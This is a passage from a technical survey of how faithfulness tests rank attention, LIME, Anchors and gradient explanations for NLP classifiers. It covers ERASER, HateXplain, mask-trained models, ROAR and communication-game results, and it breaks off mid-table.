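LIME drops from second place to last. Its lists gave the students less useful information, since 37% of its words on IMDB were punctuation or stopwords (common words such as "the"), compared with 8% of AIM's. The classifier had labelled all the reviews correctly, so the test didn't measure whether people would infer a wrong prediction from such a list.

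### Attention against LIME

Unlike the tests of L2X and AIM, the ERASER benchmark from DeYoung and colleagues includes attention. It compares attention, gradients and LIME on seven datasets, with random scores as a baseline. All three methods explain the same trained classifier, which passes the text through BERT and then an LSTM, and uses an attention layer to average the LSTM's vectors. For the two datasets with texts of thousands of words, the classifier uses simple word vectors instead of BERT.

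The tasks include identifying what a clinical trial found (Evidence Inference), answering yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ), checking claims against sources (FEVER), answering reading comprehension questions (MultiRC) and answering commonsense questions (CoS-E). Each score is an average over five sets of chosen words, which are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

| Dataset | Comp.: attention | Comp.: gradient | Comp.: LIME | Comp.: random | Suff.: attention | Suff.: gradient | Suff.: LIME | Suff.: random |
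|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
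| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME beat attention in all 14 comparisons, though on film reviews its lead in sufficiency was negligible. It beat the gradient in 12, and both exceptions were on Evidence Inference, where the classifier had an F1 of only 0.43.

Attention did little better than chance. Its comprehensiveness exceeded that of random scores by more than 0.03 only on film reviews. On sufficiency, random scores beat it on three datasets and tied with it on a fourth. These results count against raw attention as an explanation when it is applied over an LSTM, whose vectors mix information from neighbouring words. The gradient beat attention less consistently than LIME did. It did better than attention on comprehensiveness on every dataset, but worse on sufficiency on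 five.

The five lengths are percentages of the text, so the number of tokens they select varies widely between datasets. An e-SNLI pair has 16 tokens on average, so 1% and 5% both come to less than one token. In Evidence Inference, with 4,761 tokens per article, the top 1% is 48 tokens. Half of a text is hardly an explanation, yet the 50% cutoff counts as much towards the average as the others.

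Attention matched human highlights better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful. But attention's two largest leads, on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, look doubtful. On Evidence Inference, attention scored 0.506 and random token scores got 0.014, which is roughly the share of tokens that people highlighted. If the calculation joins the points of the curve with straight lines, giving every token the same score would yield about (1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507. The same formula gives 0.537 on BoolQ, where attention scored 0.525. Attention may therefore have been nearly uniform on these long texts, which would also explain why removing its top tokens made almost no difference. On the other five datasets, attention was ahead on three and LIME on two.

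### Hate speech and attention trained on highlights

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) provides a second set of paired results, on about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab labelled hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label, about 5.5 per post, so the test keeps or removes the five tokens that an explainer ranks highest. Four classifiers have scores for both attention and LIME, including two versions trained to make their attention weights match the human highlights. In the last two columns, overlap is again the area under the precision-recall curve.

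| Classifier | Comp.: attention | Comp.: LIME | Suff.: attention | Suff.: LIME | Overlap: attention | Overlap: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.278 | 0.308 | 0.001 | −0.075 | 0.643 | 0.650 |
| Recurrent, trained on highlights | 0.281 | 0.343 | 0.039 | −0.075 | 0.841 | 0.685 |
| BERT | 0.447 | 0.436 | 0.057 | 0.008 | 0.778 | 0.747 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | 0.424 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.004 | 0.626 | 0.722 |

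LIME did better in seven of the eight comparisons on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The exception was comprehensiveness on ordinary BERT, where attention led by 0.011. Attention did much better with this classifier, which had no LSTM between BERT and the output, than it did on ERASER.

Training attention on highlights did not make it more faithful. In the recurrent classifier, attention's overlap with the highlights rose from 0.643 to 0.841, but comprehensiveness hardly changed and sufficiency got slightly worse. In BERT, attention got worse on all three measures, including the overlap that the training was meant to improve. Mathew and colleagues tuned the strength of this training for classification performance, so tuning it for explanations might have given better results.

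Researchers still use this dataset to develop attention-based classifiers, as in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), but its labels may be unreliable. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a new classifier's predictions differed from 597 of the 1,922 test labels. Two specialists reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. If they were right, at least 17% of the test labels are doubtful. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't use these labels, but scores that rely on the correct label or the highlights are more vulnerable to labeling errors.

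### Attention with a score for each word

The results so far are about raw attention weights. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, changed the classifier as well. They reasoned that attention refers to a word mixed with its context, so they added a learned score sᵢ that depends only on the word itself. The classifier then averages its vectors hᵢ as

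c = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ hᵢ,

where αᵢ is the attention weight. They called this task-scaling and tried three ways of computing s, on five kinds of encoder and five datasets. Classification performance stayed about the same.

Their test is similar to comprehensiveness but stricter. It deletes only the highest-ranked token and measures how often the predicted label changes. The figures below are average percentages of changed labels, and higher is better. They compare ordinary classifiers with classifiers that use the simplest version of task-scaling, for two common attention-score formulas.

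| Ranking | Additive attention: ordinary | Additive attention: task-scaled | Dot-product attention: ordinary | Dot-product attention: task-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Attention weight × its gradient | 11.7 | 14.0 | 8.2 | 11.8 |

Task-scaling made raw attention weights a worse explanation, possibly because the weights now leave out two factors instead of one. By the formula for c, a token's contribution to the output is the product of its attention weight, its word score and the effect of its vector. The gradient with respect to the weight includes both missing factors. Across all versions, task-scaling helped in 12 of 18 comparisons, and nearly all the exceptions ranked tokens by raw attention.

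Chrysostomou and Aletras report that attention from task-scaled models also beat two gradient methods and a method that erases one word at a time. They did not include LIME in the comparison. A developer cannot apply task scaling to a finished classifier, because the word scores have to be learned in training.

### A different explainer for each text

*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021), a second paper by Chrysostomou and Aletras, chooses an explainer for each text instead of using one for the whole dataset. The procedure runs six explainers on each text: attention, attention times its gradient, LIME and three gradient methods. It masks each explainer's top words separately, measures how much the classifier's output changes, and keeps the set of words that caused the largest change.

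They score the results with normalised versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Let D(t) be the fall in the predicted class's probability when text t replaces the full text, or zero if the probability rises. Then

normalised comprehensiveness = D(x∖r) / D(empty text),

normalised sufficiency = 1 − D(r) / D(empty text).

Higher is better for both. The division makes scores comparable between classifiers, since some assign a label high probability even when given no words. In the table, SST contains short sentences from film reviews, and the Evidence Inference texts are abstracts instead of full articles.

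| Dataset | Comp.: best single explainer | Comp.: chosen per text | Suff.: best single explainer | Suff.: chosen per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| MultiRC | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| AG News | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The procedure almost guarantees gains in comprehensiveness, because it selects words by nearly the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures. Picking the best of six attempts would raise the score even if the six explainers were equally good but made different mistakes. Sufficiency is a more independent check, and it fell on three of the four datasets.

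No explainer did best on every dataset when each was used alone. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention times its gradient on MultiRC, but lower on SST. On Evidence Inference, removing attention times its gradient from the pool cut comprehensiveness from 0.84 to 0.70, while a pool of only that method and LIME reached 0.80. LIME's wins in every ERASER comparison therefore don't extend to attention with gradients, at least on classifiers built from BERT and similar transformers.

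Chrysostomou and Aletras also let the number of words vary by text. Their procedure tries every length up to a cap, normally 20% of the text, and again keeps the one with the largest effect. On MultiRC the chosen length averaged 15%, and comprehensiveness rose by about a tenth for each explainer. Masking more words doesn't always change the prediction more, since some of the additional words may count against it. Sufficiency mostly fell, as expected when the classifier sees fewer words. Letting one explainer choose more words than another therefore gives it an advantage on sufficiency that doesn't depend on which words it chooses.

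Requiring the chosen words to be adjacent can affect the scores even more than changing how many are chosen. On Evidence Inference, the best single explainer scored 0.43 on sufficiency with scattered words and 0.85 with one unbroken span of the same length, but its comprehensiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.55. An unbroken span of an abstract can contain a complete finding, which is enough for the prediction, but the same evidence may well remain elsewhere in the text when the span is removed.

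### Anchors and the length of its sets

Anchors is missing from all these comparisons, probably because they need ranked words and Anchors returns an unranked set. El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, compared it with LIME and SHAP on eight sentiment classifiers. They trained the classifiers on IMDB reviews, explained predictions on 1,973 short sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and then ran each classifier on only the words the explanation method chose. The table shows the accuracy, in percent. The LIME and SHAP results use the lowest of several cutoffs for dropping low-scoring words.

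| Classifier | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 93.15 | 68.30 | 88.54 |
| BERT | 92.60 | 67.28 | 87.63 |
| DistilBERT | 91.05 | 63.91 | 88.40 |
| RoBERTa | 88.34 | 82.32 | 88.25 |
| XLNet | 92.61 | 71.50 | 87.83 |
| Recurrent (bmLSTM) | 93.93 | 77.38 | 76.84 |
| Convolutional (CNN-MC) | 88.35 | 55.40 | 69.08 |
| Convolutional on sentence embeddings (USE) | 92.74 | 80.43 | 75.45 |

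LIME came first on all eight classifiers, and Anchors came last on six. El Zini and colleagues also say that LIME's words generally improve accuracy over the full text, but their figures don't support this, because the full-text accuracies are for IMDB reviews and the accuracies on LIME's words are for Rotten Tomatoes sentences. The convolutional classifier, for instance, has 71% on the full IMDB reviews and 88% on LIME's words from Rotten Tomatoes. They describe the test as measuring the loss of performance, which suggests that the target was the correct label, though they don't state this outright. If it was, the scores are not post-hoc accuracy.

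The length of the sets could explain much of Anchors' poor results. For example, an invented classifier might add 0.3 for each of ten mildly positive words, subtract 1, and predict "positive" if the total is above zero. It would need at least four of the ten words to predict "positive". With placeholder replacement, fixing one word gives a precision of 0.91, and fixing two gives 0.96, so Anchors stops at two. Like {good} in the earlier example, those two words fail on their own. LIME's top two words would fail too, but its top four would pass.

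El Zini and colleagues do not report how many words each explainer chose. Their sentences average only 21 words, so a LIME list of ten would contain about half the sentence, while an anchor might contain one or two words or none. Short sets, by contrast, have an advantage in precision against human highlights. Annotators marked about three words per sentence, so even the best list of ten could reach a precision of only about 30% on a typical sentence. In the same study, Anchors agreed with the highlights better than LIME or SHAP did. To separate the effect of which words are chosen from the effect of how many, the experiment would have to take only as many of LIME's top-ranked words as the anchor contains for each sentence, as Lopardo and Garreau did for logistic models.

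## Misleading scores from shortened texts, and repairs

Post-hoc accuracy, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all depend on how a classifier responds when words are missing. Most classifiers train on whole texts, so a fragment is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike their training data. If the predicted probability falls from 0.80 to 0.30 when five words are removed, the score doesn't show whether those words were important evidence or the classifier was just reacting to an unusual input.

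### What takes the place of a missing word

An experimenter can delete a word, replace its vector with zeros, or put a mask token in its place, and this choice can change which explainer scores best.

Suppose a classifier gives "clever" and "moving" a value of 1 each and all other words 0. It reverses the sign of any value directly after "not", then adds up the values. "Not only clever but moving" scores 2, which counts as positive. Explainer A chooses "only" and explainer B chooses "clever". The table shows how far the score falls when each word is removed, which is comprehensiveness measured on the raw score.

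| Method of removal | Fall without "only" (A) | Fall without "clever" (B) | Better explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 | 1 | A |
| Zero vector | 0 | 1 | B |
| Mask token | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |

Deleting "only" from "Not only clever but moving" leaves "Not clever but moving", which is ordinary English with a different meaning. Replacing "only" with a zero vector keeps an empty position between "not" and "clever", so removing the word has no effect. A mask token also keeps the position, but it has its own vector, which the classifier never learned to use. Here that vector happens to be worth 0.8, and explainer A ranks ahead of B whenever the value is above 0.5. Another training run might have made it −0.3, which would put B ahead without changing the classifier's output on any normal text.

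Sarpong and Commey list "What does feature absence mean?" among the choices that every study of this kind should report. A study can replace the missing words with something fixed, or average the classifier's output over words that could plausibly fill the gap, given the rest of the text. Averaging keeps the inputs realistic but requires an estimate of which words are plausible.

LIME and Anchors query the classifier on the same unfamiliar inputs when they build their explanations, so a bad way of hiding words can distort an explanation before anyone scores it. A simplified LIME that keeps each word with probability one half and weights all copies equally shows the effect on the invented classifier. It gives "only" and "clever" the same coefficient, 0.625, when hidden words are deleted, but gives them 0 and 1 respectively when hidden words are replaced with zero vectors. LIME's advantage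 over attention in these tests therefore depends partly on whether it hides words the same way the test does.

### Training on masked texts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that using shortened texts affects what an explanation means as well as how it scores. When such texts are unfamiliar to the classifier, its output depends partly on its random starting weights and on tendencies it had before training on the task, but readers expect an explanation to show what the classifier learned from the data.

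Their repair is to train the classifier on each text together with a copy in which random words are hidden. The copy keeps the original label, even if the words that justified it are gone. They argue in the paper's supplement that a good classifier will learn to predict from whatever evidence remains and to be less certain when little remains. The repair lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

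Five ways of hiding words were compared: deletion, a zero vector, a mask token, blocking the model's attention to the word, and averaging over replacements proposed by BERT. The BERT version was more than ten times slower than the others. The main comparison of explainers used attention blocking, which leaves the positions of the other words unchanged.

That comparison tested LIME, Anchors, the plain gradient and integrated gradients against methods that search directly for the set of words with the best score. The most successful method, parallel local search, starts from ten random sets of the required size and repeatedly proposes new sets by swapping hidden words for visible ones. It runs the classifier on each proposal and accepts it only if the score improves. Every method was allowed about 1,000 passes through the classifier, except the plain gradient, which needs only one.

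The SST-2 results include an exhaustive search, which was possible because the test used only short sentences. The figures are changes in probability, in percentage points.

| Method | Sufficiency: ordinary classifier | Sufficiency: mask-trained | Comprehensiveness: ordinary classifier | Comprehensiveness: mask-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.98 | 5.92 | 52.42 | 45.75 |
| Anchors | 3.44 | 17.69 | 30.03 | 24.19 |
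| Random search | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |
| Parallel local search | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.28 | 49.25 |
| Exhaustive search | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.29 | 49.26 |

Anchors is only 1.5 points behind LIME on sufficiency with the ordinary classifier, but almost 12 points behind with the mask-trained one. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues found that Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary classifier and worse on the mask-trained one. Comparing LIME and Anchors on ordinary classifiers can therefore give the wrong ranking as well as the wrong size of difference.

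The differences between the search methods were clearer on longer texts. Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, and it led the second-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency (over LIME, on Evidence Inference) and 17 points on comprehensiveness.

These margins overstate the advantage of search for two reasons. First, a search tries to maximise the same quantity that the test measures, and it can choose different words for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Second, it used its full budget for each of the four explanation lengths, while LIME ranked the words once and cut that ranking at each length. When the supplement divided the search budget over the four lengths, search methods beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME won 8, mostly on comprehensiveness.

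The supplement also addresses a more basic objection to search. Suppose a model counts all the 8s and 1s in a sequence and correctly reports that there are more 8s. A search could return a single 8, because that digit alone is enough to produce the same answer. De Cao and colleagues take such cases as a reason to reject search. Hase and colleagues reply that the search found what its objective specified, so the fault lies in the objective. This defence is fair, and it applies equally to Anchors, which also looks for words that are enough for a prediction.

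The comparison did not include attention, so it did not test how attention ranks against LIME under this repair. LIME still scored far higher than the plain gradient on both kinds of classifier. However, that gradient was the sum of each token's components, which ranks words in the same order as the averaged version that did badly on BERT's planted clues.

Classifiers trained with random masking often got worse scores than ordinary ones. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring ordinary classifiers on that basis, since their higher scores may come from how they happen to behave on strange inputs. Random masking also doesn't exactly reproduce the fragments that explainers create. Training on those fragments would need up to 1,000 times as many passes, and the explanations would keep changing as the classifier learned.

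### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

A classifier's outputs on fragments can be almost anything without affecting its performance on normal texts. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by adding a wrapper to an existing classifier. A second BERT model learns to tell whether an input is a full text, a set of chosen words or the text left after their removal. For fragments, it also learns which label the explanation was for. The wrapper then works as follows:

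- For a full text, it returns the original classifier's output.
- For the chosen words, it gives the explained label a probability of 1.
- For the remaining text, it gives that label a probability of 0.

The table shows comprehensiveness before and after, with the top 10% of tokens as the chosen words.

| Explainer | Film reviews: before | Film reviews: after | BoolQ: before | BoolQ: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
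| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

On film reviews, LIME's score is initially twice attention's but ends up lower. On BoolQ, attention's score falls below that of random words. With the wrapper in place, differences between explainers mostly reflect how easily the second model recognises their fragments.

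Sufficiency improved less because there was less room. On film reviews, the original classifier already gave the chosen words an average probability of 85.8%, while the remaining text got 77.7%. The wrapper changed these to 100% and 1.6%. A good combined score is also possible without any reference to the full text. In the notation used earlier, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is

p(ŷ | r) − p(ŷ | x∖r),

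because the probability for the full text cancels out. The highest possible value is 1. On film reviews the average rose from 0.14 to 0.78, and on BoolQ from 0.05 to 0.88.

On Evidence Inference, attention's comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 while the classifier's F1 stayed at 58.2. But the appendix lists the same attention and gradient scores for FEVER, where F1 was about 90, so one set is probably a copying mistake. The identical random-word scores for film reviews and BoolQ are also suspicious.

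Hsia and colleagues say that the wrapper typically leaves explanations of normal texts unchanged. This is most plausible for attention and gradients, which use only the full text. LIME also runs altered copies of the text through the wrapper, so its coefficients could change if the second model mistakes any copy for a test fragment.

The experiment shows that a high score doesn't prove an explanation faithful, because two classifiers that agree on every normal text can have completely different scores. It doesn't suggest that earlier results were rigged, since ordinary classifiers have no such wrapper. Training on masked texts makes accidental distortions less likely, but a developer who wanted a high score could still add a wrapper afterwards.

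### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") as a repair for image classifiers. It removes the inputs that the explainer ranks as most important from every example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its performance. If the explainer found important inputs, the new model should do worse than one trained after random removal. Because the new model is trained on shortened inputs, the shortened inputs it is tested on resemble its training data.

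ROAR can give a good explanation a low score when a text contains redundant evidence. For example, a classifier might rely only on "superb" in reviews that also contain "loved". An explainer that correctly picks "superb" would score poorly, since the retrained model can learn to use "loved". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore made the procedure recursive in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain, explain the new model, mask the next 10%, and continue until no tokens are left. In an artificial problem where four of the sixteen inputs were useful and interchangeable, the recursive version matched the ideal removal order, but ordinary ROAR did not.

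They summarise the result as a relative area between curves. Let xᵢ be the share of tokens masked at step i, pᵢ the performance after masking the explainer's choices, bᵢ the performance after masking random tokens, and b_end the performance with everything masked. Then

score = Σᵢ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)(bᵢ − pᵢ + bᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁) / Σᵢ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)(bᵢ + bᵢ₊₁ − 2b_end).

For example, suppose that as masking rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, random masking gives accuracies of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50%, and masking the explainer's choices gives 90, 60, 55, 50 and 50%. The score is 22.5/40, or about 56%, where zero means the explainer's choices are no better than random.

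The table gives the average scores, in percent, over five runs of an LSTM classifier with attention. Anemia and Diabetes consist of long medical records, and the bAbI tasks are artificial reading comprehension problems.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
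| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention has the highest average on five of the eight datasets and beats the plain gradient on all eight, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. On ERASER, the gradient beat attention on comprehensiveness every time. Retraining may not fully explain the reversal, because ERASER also used different classifiers and measured the predicted class's probability instead of performance on the task.

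Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful and that no explainer is always best. Their results for RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, support the second conclusion. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa, the best of the three gradient methods, but it did worse than random with the LSTM. They left attention out of the RoBERTa experiment because there is no single agreed way to combine a transformer's attention weights.

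Retraining takes a lot of computation because each round of masking needs another trained model and explanations for the entire dataset. This is practical for attention and gradients but very slow for LIME. With the compute budget that Hase and colleagues used, LIME took 2.5 hours for 500 texts from Evidence Inference. At that rate, the 7,958 training texts would take about 40 hours, and ten rounds would take more than two weeks. The retraining study included neither LIME nor Anchors, so its favorable results for attention apply only to the comparison with gradient methods.

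The test's results also apply to a type of model, not the particular classifier someone wants to explain, because each round trains a new model. The masks can also leak the label. If the explainer picks "bad" in negative reviews, masking removes the word from those reviews but may leave it in positive ones. The next model could then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. According to Madsen and colleagues, this leak can make an explainer look less faithful than it is, but not more.

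### Recursive masking without retraining

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) combined recursive masking with a classifier trained to handle masks, so they could test one fixed model. When training RoBERTa, they left half of each batch untouched and masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each text in the other half. Performance on unmasked texts did not fall on any of the 16 datasets, but training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable for the larger model on two of the artificial tasks.

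They checked whether masked texts had become familiar to the classifier. With every token masked, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the mask-trained one generally reached that level. They also compared the model's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts, separately for each explainer because the tokens it selects are not random. Mask-trained classifiers almost always passed this check, while ordinary ones often failed. Passing doesn't prove that an input is familiar, but it is better evidence than most studies of this kind provide.

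The table shows the area between the random curve and the explainer's curve on SST-2, in percentage points and without the division used above.

| Explainer | Keeping positive and negative scores apart | Using absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |

A beam search for the most damaging order of masking reached 56.4, and the length of the plain gradient reached 12.2. As with Hase and colleagues' searches, the beam search optimised what the test measured. The difference between the two columns matters more for attention. If an explainer gives words positive and negative scores, the test can remove only the words that support the prediction and push the classifier towards the opposite label. Attention weights have no signs, so a direct comparison with LIME would measure both which words matter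 and in which direction.

The study did not include attention, LIME or Anchors. Leave-one-out, like LIME, relies on masked copies, and its strong result suggests that LIME might also do well on such a classifier, but these figures don't provide a ranking against attention. The repair changed the order of some gradient methods. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients came last of three in the retraining test but was level with the best here, using absolute values. The two tests used different trained models, so this comparison is also imperfect.

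### Soft masks and normalised scores

Two repairs that require less computation change the score rather than the classifier. Zhao and Aletras proposed soft masking, which randomly zeroes parts of each word's vector with a probability based on the word's importance, so it needs no cutoff for selecting words. If a word has an importance of 0.7, soft comprehensiveness sets each component of its vector to zero with probability 0.7, and soft sufficiency keeps each component with that probability.

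A partly erased vector can still be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so partial erasure may reduce the fault without removing it. It also makes the size of the scores matter. In a 200-word review, the average attention weight is 0.005, and masking in proportion to the raw weights would remove almost nothing. LIME's coefficients can be negative, so they can't serve as probabilities. The experimenter has to convert both to a common scale, and the choice of conversion could decide which explanation scores better.

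Edin and colleagues addressed a different weakness, which is that the highest and lowest achievable scores vary from one classifier to another. They normalise a score that averages over successive removals:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

This method goes further than that of Chrysostomou and Aletras, who divided by the fall for an empty text, because it takes its limits from the best and worst orders of removal. Finding these limits requires an exhaustive search for short texts and an approximate one for long texts.

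Normalisation can change which explainer has the higher average score across texts, but not which scores higher on a single text, because it applies the same formula to both explainers there. Suppose the limits are 0 and 0.1 on one text and 0 and 0.8 on another. Explainer A scores 0.02 and 0.60, and explainer B scores 0.09 and 0.50. Before normalisation, A has the higher average, 0.31 against 0.295. Afterwards B leads by 0.76 to 0.48, because the first text now counts as much as the second. Normalisation could therefore shrink or widen a published lead for LIME over attention. But the limits come from the same strange fragments as the scores, so normalisation doesn't correct for the classifier's unfamiliarity with them.

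### Masking from the start of training

In an August 2026 paper from the AI company Guide Labs, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues move the repair from the classifier's final training to the training of the language model itself. They start with the conditions an explanation must meet to be faithful and build them into the model's training. For explanations that point to input words, they measure a word's effect against a "trained absence baseline", a form of missing input that the model has learned to handle.

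Steerling-8B learns by reconstructing text in which random tokens have been replaced by masks. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all, much as in the RoBERTa experiment. The model therefore learns that a mask means "no information at this position", so masking a word no longer produces an unfamiliar input. Because masking is part of the training, the model needs no separate repair later, but this does not help someone who wants to explain an existing classifier. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models that had used roughly 2 to 16 times more computing power.

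The paper describes masked inputs as in-distribution "by construction", which is true of random masks. But an explainer hides words selectively, so the RoBERTa study tested each explainer's masks separately. Steerling-8B is also a text generator, and its masking objective does not show how attention compares with LIME or Anchors on a classification task.

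## Predicting from the chosen words with a new classifier or a person

Training on masked texts helps the original classifier handle fragments. Alternatively, a new classifier or a person can predict from the chosen words. If the new classifier is trained only on chosen words, short lists of words are its normal input, so unfamiliar inputs are largely no longer a problem. But neither the new classifier nor the person is the model being explained, so their success is weaker evidence about that model.

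### Communication success rate

In the communication game of Treviso and Martins, the communication success rate (CSR) over N test texts is

CSR = (1/N) Σₙ 1{ C(xₙ) = L(E(xₙ, C(xₙ))) }.

Here C is the classifier, E is the explainer, L is the reader (the "layperson"), and 1{…} equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The explainer receives the classifier's prediction along with the text, which matters a great deal.

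They trained LSTM classifiers with attention on five datasets. For each explainer, they then trained a linear bag-of-words reader to predict the classifier's output from the k words that explainer chose. They set k to five for SST, four for SNLI and ten for the others. On SNLI, the explainer chose words from the premise only, and the reader also received the whole hypothesis. The table gives CSR in percent for explainers of the same classifier.

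| Explainer | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 69.41 | 67.30 | 92.38 | 58.27 | 75.83 |
| Gradient times input | 79.35 | 86.30 | 96.49 | 70.54 | 76.74 |
| Erasure | 80.12 | 92.17 | 97.31 | 78.72 | 77.88 |
| Top-k attention | 84.18 | 93.06 | 97.59 | 81.00 | 78.66 |

Attention ranks first on all five datasets, but two of them can show only small differences between the explainers. The AG News task was to separate world news from business news, and ten words make up about a quarter of an average article, so even random words gave a CSR of 92%. On SNLI, the reader reached about 74% from the hypothesis alone. Yelp, with five possible ratings and longer texts, distinguishes the explainers better.

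The narrow gap between attention and erasure is almost no evidence about post-hoc methods in general, because erasure in this experiment selected every word by its attention weight. Erasure normally means leave-one-out scoring of every word. Here, it took the word with the most attention, replaced its vector with zeros, ran the classifier again, and repeated this until it had k words. On IMDB, its lists had an average overlap of 0.85 with those of top-k attention, compared with 0.35 for the gradient method.

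Treviso and Martins conclude that attention has an advantage over gradient and erasure methods. They did not run LIME or Anchors, so that conclusion doesn't extend to either. The gradient method was also at a disadvantage, because it ranked words by absolute value and could select words that were strong evidence against the prediction.

Longer lists don't always help: on IMDB and SNLI, CSR rose with k at first and then fell. If an explainer passes on every word, the reader learns nothing about how the classifier behaves. Sparse attention determines how many words to select. On IMDB, one version selected about 13 words on average and reached a CSR of 93.24%, while another selected 28 and reached 92.55%. These scores come from different classifiers, though, and Treviso and Martins warn that CSR is comparable only between explainers of the same classifier.

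They also had two annotators guess the labels of 200 texts from each of IMDB and SNLI after seeing the chosen words as a shuffled cloud. On IMDB, the annotators' guesses matched the classifier's prediction 89.25% of the time with five words chosen by attention or by erasure, and 73.50% with the gradient method. On SNLI, they matched 72.00% of the time with attention, 72.50% with erasure and 65.75% with gradients.

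The SNLI annotators matched the correct label much more often than they matched the classifier's prediction. With the words chosen by attention, the rates were 82.75% and 72.00%. The annotators could read the whole hypothesis and were probably solving part of the inference problem themselves, so a person's success is weak evidence about what the classifier did.

### Classifiers that see only the chosen words

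Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, turn the new reader into the product. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. Train a classifier on full texts and score its input words with any explainer.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the unbroken span with the highest total score, and discard the rest of the text.
3. Train a second classifier on what remains, and use that one to make predictions.

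The second classifier receives only the chosen words, so it can't have used any others. Its explanation is faithful in that sense, however complicated the network is. But this guarantee doesn't cover the first classifier. The scores in stage 1 need not be faithful to anything, as Jain and colleagues point out, so good results with attention don't show that attention explained the model it came from. Jain and colleagues also accept that the method doesn't explain why these words were selected. The selection may have depended on the whole text.

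They tested gradients and BERT's attention, averaged over the heads of the second-to-last layer. They name LIME as another option for stage 1 but didn't run it. The figures are F1 scores against the correct labels, averaged over classes, with the share of the text kept in parentheses.

| Input to the second classifier | SST (20%) | AG News (20%) | Evidence Inference (10%) | Film reviews (30%) | MultiRC (20%) |
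|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, top words | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
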